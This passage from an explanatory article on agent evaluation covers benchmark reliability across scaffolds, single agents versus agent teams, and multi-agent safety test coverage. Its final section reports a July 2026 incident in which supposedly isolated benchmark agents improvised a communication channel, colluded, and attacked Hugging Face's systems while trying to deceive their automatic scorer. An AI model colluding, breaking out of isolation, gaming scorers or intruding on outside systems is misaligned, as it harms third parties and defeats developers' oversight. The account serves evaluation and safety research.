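Adding tasks shrinks the 0.02 and the 0.033, but the 0.25 stays the same as long as there are only two scaffolds. With 300 runs per model, testing 50 tasks in six scaffolds is therefore much more reliable than testing 150 tasks in two.

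### Nine benchmarks, few scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from a larger version of HAL, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The table gives their reliability estimates for ranking complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) and for ranking the models themselves.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
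|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
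| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The most reliable benchmark for ranking models has 45 tasks, and the least reliable has 300. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.097, the gain for the airline tasks. If the effects are normally distributed, as the analysis assumes, the airline ranking would then put a random pair of models in the right order about 80% of the time instead of 77%.

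The reliability estimates for models appear to assume testing in a single scaffold, although each benchmark has two or three. For the airline tasks, Hardy and colleagues publish average variance shares of 0.035 for models, 0.033 for the model-task interaction, 0.020 for the model-scaffold interaction and 0.386 for the residual. With these shares and one scaffold, the formula gives a reliability of 0.55, close to the 0.572 in the table. It gives 0.78 with three scaffolds, and 0.64 with one scaffold and unlimited tasks. Going from one scaffold to three would thus raise reliability by about 0.23, while unlimited tasks would raise it by only 0.08. A developer who averages over several scaffolds can therefore expect a more reliable ranking than the table suggests.

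Reliability can be low even with good tasks, because $\sigma_M^2$ is small when the models are nearly equal. The same benchmark could rank a more varied group of models well.

The estimates are also imprecise. Hardy and colleagues calculated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the models if both ran the same tasks. For Online-Mind2Web, the result was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, and only two of 24 did on SWE-bench Verified Mini, so the split between model and scaffold on these two benchmarks depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. People also tend to design a scaffold for a particular benchmark, so the 13 scaffolds are not a random sample.

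Kapoor and colleagues found that the prompt for one of the three airline scaffolds contained examples from the benchmark, and they dropped that scaffold's results. Hardy and colleagues still list it among their scaffolds. If the leaked examples helped all models equally, they would not affect the ranking, but if they helped some more than others, the leak would count as a model-scaffold interaction.

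### Complete systems and absolute scores

Rankings of complete systems are much more reliable because a good scaffold, or a good match between scaffold and model, now counts as part of what the test should detect. Let $V$ be the variance between systems, which is the sum of the model, scaffold and model-scaffold variances. Let $W$ be the sum of the model-task variance, the task-scaffold variance and the residual. The reliability is then

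$$E\rho_{MA}^2=\frac{V}{V+W/n_i}$$

Suppose that in the invented example the scaffold variance is 0.5 and the task-scaffold variance is 1. The variance between systems is then 2, the error with 50 tasks is 5.29 / 50 = 0.106, and the reliability is 0.95. Adding tasks helps here because all the error terms shrink as the number of tasks grows, but 50 tasks are already enough for a stable ranking of the systems.

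That is encouraging for developers choosing between finished products, but less so for those choosing between versions of one product, because versions differ far less than the systems on a public leaderboard. If the variance between versions of the refund desk were 0.1 instead of 2, the same 50 tasks would rank them with a reliability of only 0.49.

Scores can change even when the ranking is stable. If a new set of tasks is harder, every model's score falls, but the order may stay the same. Task difficulty and scaffold quality therefore count as measurement error when the score itself matters, as it would if the shop allowed any model that passes 80% of cases. Hardy and colleagues found that models' scores were less reliable than their rankings on all nine benchmarks, with score reliability close to zero on several. They conclude that the HAL data cannot support reliable absolute scores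 for models.

### Pooling benchmarks

Some models do well on one benchmark for reasons that do not carry over to others. This model-benchmark interaction is a source of error that can be averaged out only by using more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a ranking of models on agent tasks in general has a reliability of about 0.44 when it is based on one benchmark, and 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over nine.

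Each benchmark in the pool can be small. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine would cost $8,144 in total and give a reliability of about 0.71, while running every task costs more than $47,000. The quality of the individual benchmarks still matters. When Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks, the pooled reliability fell below 0.67. Pooling also doesn't remove the model-scaffold interaction, so even unlimited benchmarks in a single scaffold would reach a reliability of only about 0.80, based on the published variance shares.

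The increase from 0.44 to 0.75 applies to a claim about agent tasks in general. A shop that wants the best model for refunds gains little by adding olympiad programming to its 30 cases, because it wants to measure ability specific to refunds. The equivalent of pooling for the shop would be to combine several refund benchmarks by different authors.

### A check against four outside benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues tested whether their adjusted model estimates hold outside HAL by comparing them with results on four other benchmarks. They did the same with each model's simple average score on HAL. Two of the outside benchmarks overlap with benchmarks in HAL, so for those comparisons they first removed the related HAL benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

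| Outside benchmark | Models | Simple average | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard v4 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |

The adjusted estimates agree better with all four, but the samples are small. On τ²-bench, the six models form 15 pairs, of which the simple average ordered 10 correctly and the adjusted estimate ordered 14. Hardy and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the four differences by resampling the models, and all of the intervals include zero.

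The check is also limited to the statistical adjustment. It doesn't test the benefit of pooling, because both rankings use several benchmarks. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, so a simple average penalises models that ran on the hard ones, and correcting this could account for much of the improvement. Still, the check uses outside results, a form of external validation that few benchmark studies attempt.

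### When the scaffold is a team

In a multi-agent system, the scaffold includes how many agents there are, what each one does, which agents can message which others, and which one makes the final decision. If arrangements of agents behave like the scaffolds on HAL, a test in a single arrangement cannot show which model is best for multi-agent work in general, however many cases it includes. This is an inference, because HAL was not designed to compare agent teams. Differences between models could depend on the arrangement more or less than they depended on the scaffold on HAL.

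There are reasons to expect a large one. The refund desk can use different models for intake and payments, unlike a single agent, which has one model. The formula would then need a variance for each role and another for how well the two models work together. The planner-executor experiment suggests that the pairing of models affects results.

The right test design for the refund desk depends on what the developers need to decide. If they will deploy one pair of agents, they should test that pair and spend their budget on representative cases. If they want to recommend a payments model to other shops, they should run each candidate in several arrangements, for instance with different intake models, with and without a supervising agent, and with different rules about who may refuse. In the invented example, moving from two scaffolds to six helped more than any number of extra cases would.

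The arrangements must differ in ways that matter to users. Six rewordings of one supervisor prompt, like six versions of one refund story, would give little more information than one. Every model should also run in every arrangement. If the stronger models run only with a supervisor and the weaker ones only without one, no statistical method can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the supervisor without further assumptions.

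### One system over repeated runs

A ranking of models can be stable even when each model behaves erratically. Suppose one refund desk passes any given case 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, at random. The first will almost certainly score higher over 100 cases, but a customer who sends it the same request twice may get different answers. A ranking can also be unstable when the desks never change their answers. If each handles half of all possible cases correctly, which one scores higher depends entirely on the cases in the test.

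Most HAL results come from a single run per combination, so they cannot show how consistent a system is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this directly. They ran 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 tasks and on 26 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found sound. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of passes on task $t$, the consistency on that task is

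$$c_t=1-4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

and outcome consistency is the average of $c_t$ over all tasks.

A task contributes 1 if the agent passes all five runs or fails all five, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Unlike pass^k, the measure gives full credit for consistent failure. τ-bench's empty agent would score 1, so developers need to read consistency alongside accuracy. With only five runs, the measure also somewhat overstates consistency. An agent that passed each run on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, although its long-run consistency is zero.

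Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and how well agents judged their own chances of success into an overall score. Across 24 months of model releases, this score improved only slightly (moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA), while accuracy rose much more. Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes deliberate randomness, so agents that run at a higher temperature may vary more.

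They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one might make the same model more or less consistent. Their results therefore apply to particular combinations of model and scaffold, and cannot show whether the models would rank in the same order with a different scaffold. HAL has the opposite limitation, with several scaffolds but hardly any repeated runs.

Developers need both kinds of data because repeated runs do little to make a ranking more reliable. If the whole residual in the invented example with 50 tasks and two scaffolds were chance variation between runs, running everything five times would cut that error term from 0.033 to 0.007 but raise the reliability only from 0.77 to 0.78. The same five runs would, however, show whether the refund desk gives a customer with a leaking kettle the same answer every time.

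## Comparisons of agent teams with single agents

Testing several arrangements of agents does not show whether a job needs more than one agent. The refund desk team passed 15 of its 30 cases, but a single agent with the same policy and payment tool might have passed 20. Comparing the two fairly is hard because many test problems contain no work that a team could divide among its agents, and teams usually use more computation.

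### What a second agent could add

Developers usually expect a team of agents to help in three ways. Each agent reads only what its job requires, so a long policy, for example, doesn't crowd out a customer's messages. Several agents can search or calculate at once. Agents with different information, skills or permissions can also share decisions and check each other.

A short exam question may exercise none of these. It fits in one context, each step depends on the one before, and every agent receives the same text. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this argument formally. Let $C$ be everything a single agent can read, $Y$ the correct answer, and $M$ the messages that agents write from $C$. Then

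$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages cannot add information about the answer, so an ideal reader of $C$ does at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$. Real models are not ideal readers, and a short summary may help one that overlooks facts in a long text. The argument also assumes that one agent is allowed to see everything.

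Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. They gave the single agent and five team designs equal allowances of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers. With 100 thinking tokens, the best team design averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela consider that allowance too small for useful reasoning. At every larger allowance, the single agent was either best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0%.

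### Six team builders against five votes

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that design agent teams automatically: DyLAN, MAS-Zero, ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra. Some design a team for each question, while others search for a good design beforehand. The main single-agent baseline was self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question five times and the most common answer becomes the final one.

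The table gives the results with GPT-5. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, HLE-Maths has advanced mathematics problems, SWE-Bench Lite has software repairs, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about a fixed collection of documents. The last column shows the highest-scoring of the six programs.

| Benchmark | Test questions | One attempt | Vote of five | Best automatic team |
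|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 166 | 87.1% | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) |
| HLE-Maths | 168 | 29.9% | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 168 | 43.9% | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 268 | 83.3% | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) |

On SWE-Bench Lite, the best team scored 12 points higher than one attempt by a single agent, but lower than a vote over five single-agent attempts. A study that allowed the single agent only one attempt would have attributed the gain to teamwork, even though repeated attempts also produce it.

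The teams' behaviour helps explain this. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, so they had little to discuss. Half of AFlow's 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that automatic teams consistently do worse than self-consistency, but their results include exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE-Maths, MaAS answered 58 of 168 questions correctly for $249, while self-consistency with a vote of five answered 44 correctly for $244. Each method was run only once, so the comparison needs repeating, but cost does not explain the difference.

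The study reports costs but does not equalise them, and two of its choices favour the single agent. First, its single-agent scores are the best observed across several sets of runs. If each score were the highest of six equally good measurements, it would be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average, which could account for small leads such as the one on GPQA-Diamond. Second, the teams' costs include the search for a design. A company would pay for that search once and spread its cost over later questions, although MAS-Zero would remain expensive because it searches again for every question.

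The negative results therefore apply to six automatic team builders with default settings, tested mostly on tasks that one agent can handle in one context. They are weak evidence about teams that people design for a particular job.

### A task built for a team

Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task to suit teams, with 588 test problems about stock trading. Each problem gives price tables for several companies and the transactions of two to six investors. The agent must work out when each investor could have reached a profit target and who reached it first or last. The calculations for different investors are independent, so agents can do them in parallel.

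The automatic teams again gained little. With GPT-5, the best of them scored 63.0% and cost 1.9 times as much as the vote of five, which scored 57.0%. A team that the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% and cost $555, only 16% more than the vote ($478). In this team, one agent identifies the investors and targets, others extract the relevant transactions and prices, and others calculate using only those extracts. A Python program passes the work between the agents and makes the final comparison.

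This result doesn't establish that several agents were necessary, though it is impressive as a way of dividing up the work. The single agent had no Python program to organise its work. The researchers also wrote the procedure that generates the answers, so they knew which steps the team should follow. A single GPT-5 agent can easily read the average prompt, which is about 4,300 tokens by the researchers' own statistics, even though they describe the task as heavy on context. Parallel work saves time, but the accuracy score doesn't measure speed.

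A useful control would give one agent the same list of steps and the same program, and have it work through the investors in turn. If it also scored about 96%, the team's score would be due to the procedure rather than to the use of several agents. The hand-designed team did not help every model. GPT-4o scored 22.6% with the team and 22.1% with the vote, apparently because the model kept making errors in retrieval and calculation.

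### A fair comparison

A fair comparison changes only how the work is divided. Both sides use the same model, tools, information and budget in tokens or money. The single agent may spend its budget on repeated attempts, but it must choose among them by a rule that would work in deployment, such as a majority vote. Picking whichever attempt matches the answer key would give it an unfair advantage.

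Before running anything, the developers should also write down why the task might need a team. They can record how much each agent has to read, which parts of the task can proceed independently, and what information one agent cannot have. This gives them predictions to test. For example, if the hand-designed team does better on the trading task because its agents have separate contexts, its lead should grow as the number of investors rises from two to six.

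Suppose five agents judge whether a shop should pay disputed refunds. For each refund, every agent reads 3,000 tokens of policy and messages and writes a 1,000-token answer. In a second round, each agent rereads that material along with the other four answers and writes a new 1,000-token answer, and the majority decides. The first round uses 20,000 tokens (5 × 4,000) and the second uses 40,000 (5 × 8,000), so the team uses as many tokens as 15 separate attempts by one agent.

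On 70% of the disputes, a single attempt is right 80% of the time. The other 30% are so unclear that a single attempt is right only half the time. The expected results are as follows.

| System | Tokens per dispute | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 4,000 | 71% |
| Five agents, two rounds | 60,000 | 82% |
| One agent, vote of 5 | 20,000 | 81% |
| One agent, vote of 15 | 60,000 | 85% |

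The team scores 11 points higher than the single agent, but its discussion adds only one of those points and triples the cost. A vote on the team's first-round answers would score 81% without any discussion. When both have the same budget, the single agent scores three points higher than the team.

For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the equivalent number of single-agent attempts as

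$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. Here it is 10 + 20 × 0.25 = 15. Equal money can give a different number. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the team's budget buys 12.5 attempts.

Budgets need not match exactly. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, if a team beats a single agent whose budget is at least as large as the team's, the team has a real advantage over that agent. If a single agent does equally well on the same budget or a smaller one, the team has no advantage over the best single agent that could be run on the team's budget.

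In this example, voting can't take the single agent above 85%, however many attempts it makes, because voting can't do better than a coin toss on the unclear disputes. A team could score higher if one of its members could check the warehouse log, but a fair comparison would then give the single agent the log too.

### Published comparisons under stronger baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies, including the one by Jwalapuram and colleagues. Teams had beaten a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Across all comparisons with repeated attempts or a matched resource, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single agents.

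One of the nine, by Choi, Zhu and Li, closely resembles the invented example. In that study, discussion among five agents made their answers worse on average. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one attempt scored an average of 67.0%, a vote on the five agents' first answers 74.7%, and debate among the five 71.5%.

Six of the nine studies were designed to scrutinise claims about teams, and one study contributed 180 of the 516 team configurations, so the average of −4.2 points does not estimate how often teams help in general.

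Whether a team helps may also depend on how well a single agent already does. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 260 configurations, in which using a team improved results when a single agent was weak and began to worsen them once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. Chance alone can produce part of such a pattern, because bad luck that lowers the single agent's score raises the team's apparent gain by the same amount. The benchmarks in that study also had no customer who could act during the task, so the 45% threshold may not apply to a refund desk.

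### When no agent has all the information

A task can require agents to communicate if each holds only part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 problems in which five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one.

Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for voting without communication, which used almost the same number of tokens. Debate therefore clearly won the equal-budget test, but both methods scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. All five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of problems. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

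Developers should therefore ask whether the information has to be split. If the refund desk's intake agent can pass the whole conversation to the payments agent, a single agent could read it too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes teams as most defensible where there are real differences between the agents, such as in their permissions, models or owners. A shop might reasonably keep a separate payments agent because only that agent may send money, even if a single agent scored just as well.

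### Ten teams of ten

The best evidence in favour of teams comes from long tasks. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the best of 100 independent agents with the best of ten teams of ten on 12 tasks, such as speeding up graphics-processor code and writing formal proofs. All of the agents used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours and could check their solutions with an automatic scorer. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they shared a forum where they posted what they had tried.

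The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The teams' scores were 27% higher on average, but more than half of that gain came from one proof-writing task, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. The median gain was about 13%.

Repeated attempts help through variation, since the best of many attempts is usually well above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

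$$\mu+\sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the nodes of a graph, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and one team averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts a best score of 81.7 for 100 agents (52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51) and 92.1 for ten teams (79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54). The higher average more than made up for having fewer attempts.

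On the graph task, doubling a single agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its mean score by 0.7 points, while two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours gained 5.4 points.

The way the agents were organised also affected their performance. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents, it scored below the best of ten teams of ten. Teams with a manager that assigned the work did worse than independent agents on three tasks, partly because workers had to wait for instructions.

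The budgets were equal in agents and working time but not necessarily in tokens. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams, so the "best of ten" is close to a single observation and could change considerably in a repeat. The result also depends on a scorer that lets an agent submit many versions of a program and keep the fastest, which isn't possible in work such as issuing refunds.

### Five forms of coordination

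*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) treats coordination as a separate layer of a system that determines who talks to whom, who decides and when the work stops. The study varied only this layer. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, with the same tools in every arrangement and web search turned off. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

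| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until forecasts agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

The study has no arrangement with only one forecast, but the three independent forecasts work like repeated attempts by a single agent. Only the sequence scored better than these, by 0.006, and it cost 3.6 times as much. For what the sequence cost, one agent could have made about 11 forecasts instead of three. The agents could also look up the market price, which scored 0.152, so a program that copied it would have done at least as well as all five arrangements.

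Requiring agents to agree could make their forecasts less accurate on individual questions. For example, the actress Renate Reinsve received an award nomination. The other four arrangements gave this a probability of 83% to 87%, but the agents that had to agree settled on 35%.

None of the ten pairwise differences was statistically significant in a t-test, even before correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that forced agreement is worse than the other arrangements, if the observed differences are accurate. Detecting a difference between the sequence and the three independent forecasts would take roughly 2,000 or more, far more than anyone is likely to write by hand.

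## Test coverage and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Comparisons between teams and single agents can detect only failures that the test cases make possible. If none of the refund desk's 30 cases gives its two agents a reason to cover up a mistake together, even a perfect score is no evidence that they wouldn't. Safety test results likewise depend on which failures researchers thought to include.

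### What researchers have tested

A small literature survey, written for a college class, found 32 papers that evaluate multi-agent systems built on language models. The author sorted the failures these papers measure into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together effectively; conflict, where agents with partly different goals cause harm; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. Twenty-six papers measured miscoordination, roughly half measured conflict and five measured collusion, with some papers counted more than once.

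All five collusion papers used party games, such as Avalon and Werewolf, where secret teams deceive the other players. A high score shows that agents can keep secrets and mislead others, but it is weak evidence that they would do so at work, because deception is part of the game. The author also looked for tests of the dangers that AI companies list in their safety policies, such as cyberattacks. Three papers measured persuasion, one autonomy and one AI research skills. Most of the listed dangers had no multi-agent test.

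To find the papers, the author took the first 500 results of a keyword search on Google Scholar and had OpenAI's o1 model screen the abstracts. The author read the remaining 85 papers and kept 29, then added two from reference lists and one suggested by colleagues. In a check of 30 search results, o1 had missed no relevant paper, but the survey does not report how many of those 30 were relevant, so the check is weak evidence about how many it missed elsewhere. One person did all the sorting. The search probably also missed blog posts and company reports, which are common in AI safety, and the survey's newest references date from 2025.

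The split of 26 to five describes what researchers study, and failures in real deployments could occur in quite different proportions. It also counts papers instead of cases, so a paper with a thousand collusion scenarios would count the same as one with ten. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that researchers had neglected collusion.

### A sampling frame for cases

Pollsters draw samples from a sampling frame, a list of everyone they could choose, such as an electoral roll. They can compare the sample with the list to see which groups are missing. Nobody has a list of all multi-agent deployments, but developers can list the features that vary between deployments and check which combinations their test cases include. The table gives one possible frame.

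| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2; 3–10; 11–100; more than 100 |
| Models | Same; different |
| Communication | Through a channel the designers provide; through one the agents improvise |
| Governance | One organisation; several with agreed rules; no common authority |
| Kind of failure | Miscoordination; conflict; collusion |
| Severity | Low; medium; high |

The governance values come from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. It defines three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents can be assumed to share. The refund desk belongs to the first tier, singular governance, because one shop controls both agents. If the desk negotiated with suppliers' agents in a marketplace with shared rules, it would belong to the second, federated governance. If it dealt with strangers'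 agents over public infrastructure, it would belong to the third, open environments. Each successive tier adds kinds of failure, and the deploying organisation can control fewer of them on its own.

The frame has 432 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3), so 30 cases can cover at most 7% of them. With pairwise testing, 12 well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair of values, such as "more than 100 agents" and "an improvised channel", at least once. This method can miss failures that require three features at once, and developers have to replace any combination that makes no sense for their system.

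Developers also need a more detailed list of failures than the frame's three kinds. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, describe six failure modes:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's error spreads as other agents build on it.
- **Communication failures:** agents lose or misread information, or get stuck in a conversational loop.
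- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, wants or will do.
- **Mixed motive dynamics:** each agent does what is best for its own goal, and the combined result is worse for everyone.

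The first five are mostly forms of miscoordination and the sixth is a form of conflict, so a benchmark could have cases for all six and still contain no collusion. Collusion is missing from the list because the 2025 report covers agents under one organisation's control and emphasises unreliable agents over deceptive ones. Reid and colleagues judged at the time that most risks to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough. Their 2026 report covers more settings but is also a selection, weighted by current evidence. Lists derived from traces, such as the MAST taxonomy, include only failures that occurred in the systems their authors ran.

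### Three suites in the frame

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark, SAFEFLOWBENCH, to test its own protocol for safer agents. The benchmark has 332 scenarios about threats such as misleading web pages and 25 concurrency scenarios in which two to five agents compete for shared resources. In a race condition, for instance, two agents change the same record at once and the result depends on which finishes last. All 25 concurrency scenarios concern miscoordination. The protocol includes locks that let only one agent use a resource at a time, so a good result may show that the locks work without showing much about other failures.

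The 30 planner-executor scenarios also cover a small part of the frame. They have two agents, usually with different models, and a fixed route from one to the other. Their main failure, complying with an outsider's harmful request, does not fit any of the three kinds of failure well. The Concordia Contest covers conflict, and its agents all use the same language model and interact through a Game Master.

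In all three suites, the designers provide the means of interaction. The survey of 32 papers included only evaluations with a predefined structure through which agents interact. A test that gives each agent a separate task would normally not qualify, even if the agents found a way to work together.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more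 than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the participating agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

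Faulty tasks contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. If each discussed task counts once, the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

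The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so hundreds of agents worked on a problem that did not exist.

### Comparing the incident with the frame

Neither METR nor OpenAI compares the incident with published multi-agent benchmarks, so this comparison is an inference from their accounts. The high-severity incident involved collusion, an improvised channel and more than 100 agents, most of them running the same model. The 25 concurrency scenarios differ from it in the number of agents, the channel and the kind of failure. The planner-executor scenarios and the Concordia Contest also lack an improvised channel. These three suites do not represent the whole field, and OpenAI or other developers may have unpublished tests that resemble the incident more closely.

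The number of agents matters because a large group can fail in ways that a small one almost never will. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board unprompted. The chance that at least one agent does so is 0.05% in a test with five agents and 86% in a group of 20,000. Repeating the five-agent test 4,000 times would involve just as many agents, but an agent that started a board would have at most four readers, so the tests could not show what happens when hundreds join.

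Using the same model may also have mattered. METR observed that agents often understood terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context. It suggests that the agents implicitly shared enough context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A test that pairs different models might miss this effect.

OpenAI distinguishes the channels provided to agents from those the agents improvise. It trains its models to communicate through a collaboration tool and believes the habit generalised to situations where the tool was switched off. A test of how well agents use the tool would not have measured whether they communicate without it.

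The six failure modes describe parts of the incident. The shared mistake about the scorer resembles conformity bias, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, which is ordinary miscoordination. But the most serious problem was that the agents cooperated effectively on something their developer did not want. A test that rewarded cooperation would have counted much of their behaviour as a success. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect from mixed motives.

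The incident also shows that the frame lacks at least two features. The first is whether the task can be done. The audits of τ-bench removed faulty tasks because such tasks make capable agents look worse, but the same clean-up would have removed the condition that set off this incident. Developers who want to know how agents react to impossible tasks need to keep some, label them, and score them separately from the capability test.

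The second missing feature is who can be harmed. OpenAI ran all the agents, so the system belonged to the singular-governance tier, yet the damage reached another company. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues associate population-scale failures with open environments, though they also warn generally of agents that acquire collective abilities nobody sanctioned. A developer who chose test cases only by tier could therefore omit large-scale collusion among its own agents. Recording who controls the agents separately from who can be harmed would reveal that gap.

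### Coverage and frequency

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report distinguishes a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences are. A benchmark covers a failure mode if at least one sound test case would reveal it. Frequency is the share of runs, conversations or deployments in which the failure occurs, so measuring it requires a representative sample and a known total.

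The two goals require very different numbers of cases. One case with a sound scoring rule is enough to add collusion to the refund desk's benchmark. But if the desk shows no collusion in 30 independent runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the collusion rate still extends to about 11%. Bringing the upper limit below 0.1% would take about 3,800 independent runs without collusion, all resembling real use.

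A single event is enough to show a gap in test coverage. If a safety case assumes that isolated agents will not coordinate, the July incident is a counterexample, however rare such events may be. The incident can't be used to estimate how often agents coordinate, because there is no suitable total to divide by. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. The published reports do not give the exact number of agents launched. The attackers would be 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000.

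These percentages do not apply to agents in ordinary use. OpenAI selected the transcripts it gave METR because the agents in them had used the message board or taken part in the intrusion, and the investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and some had far larger budgets than customers can buy. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

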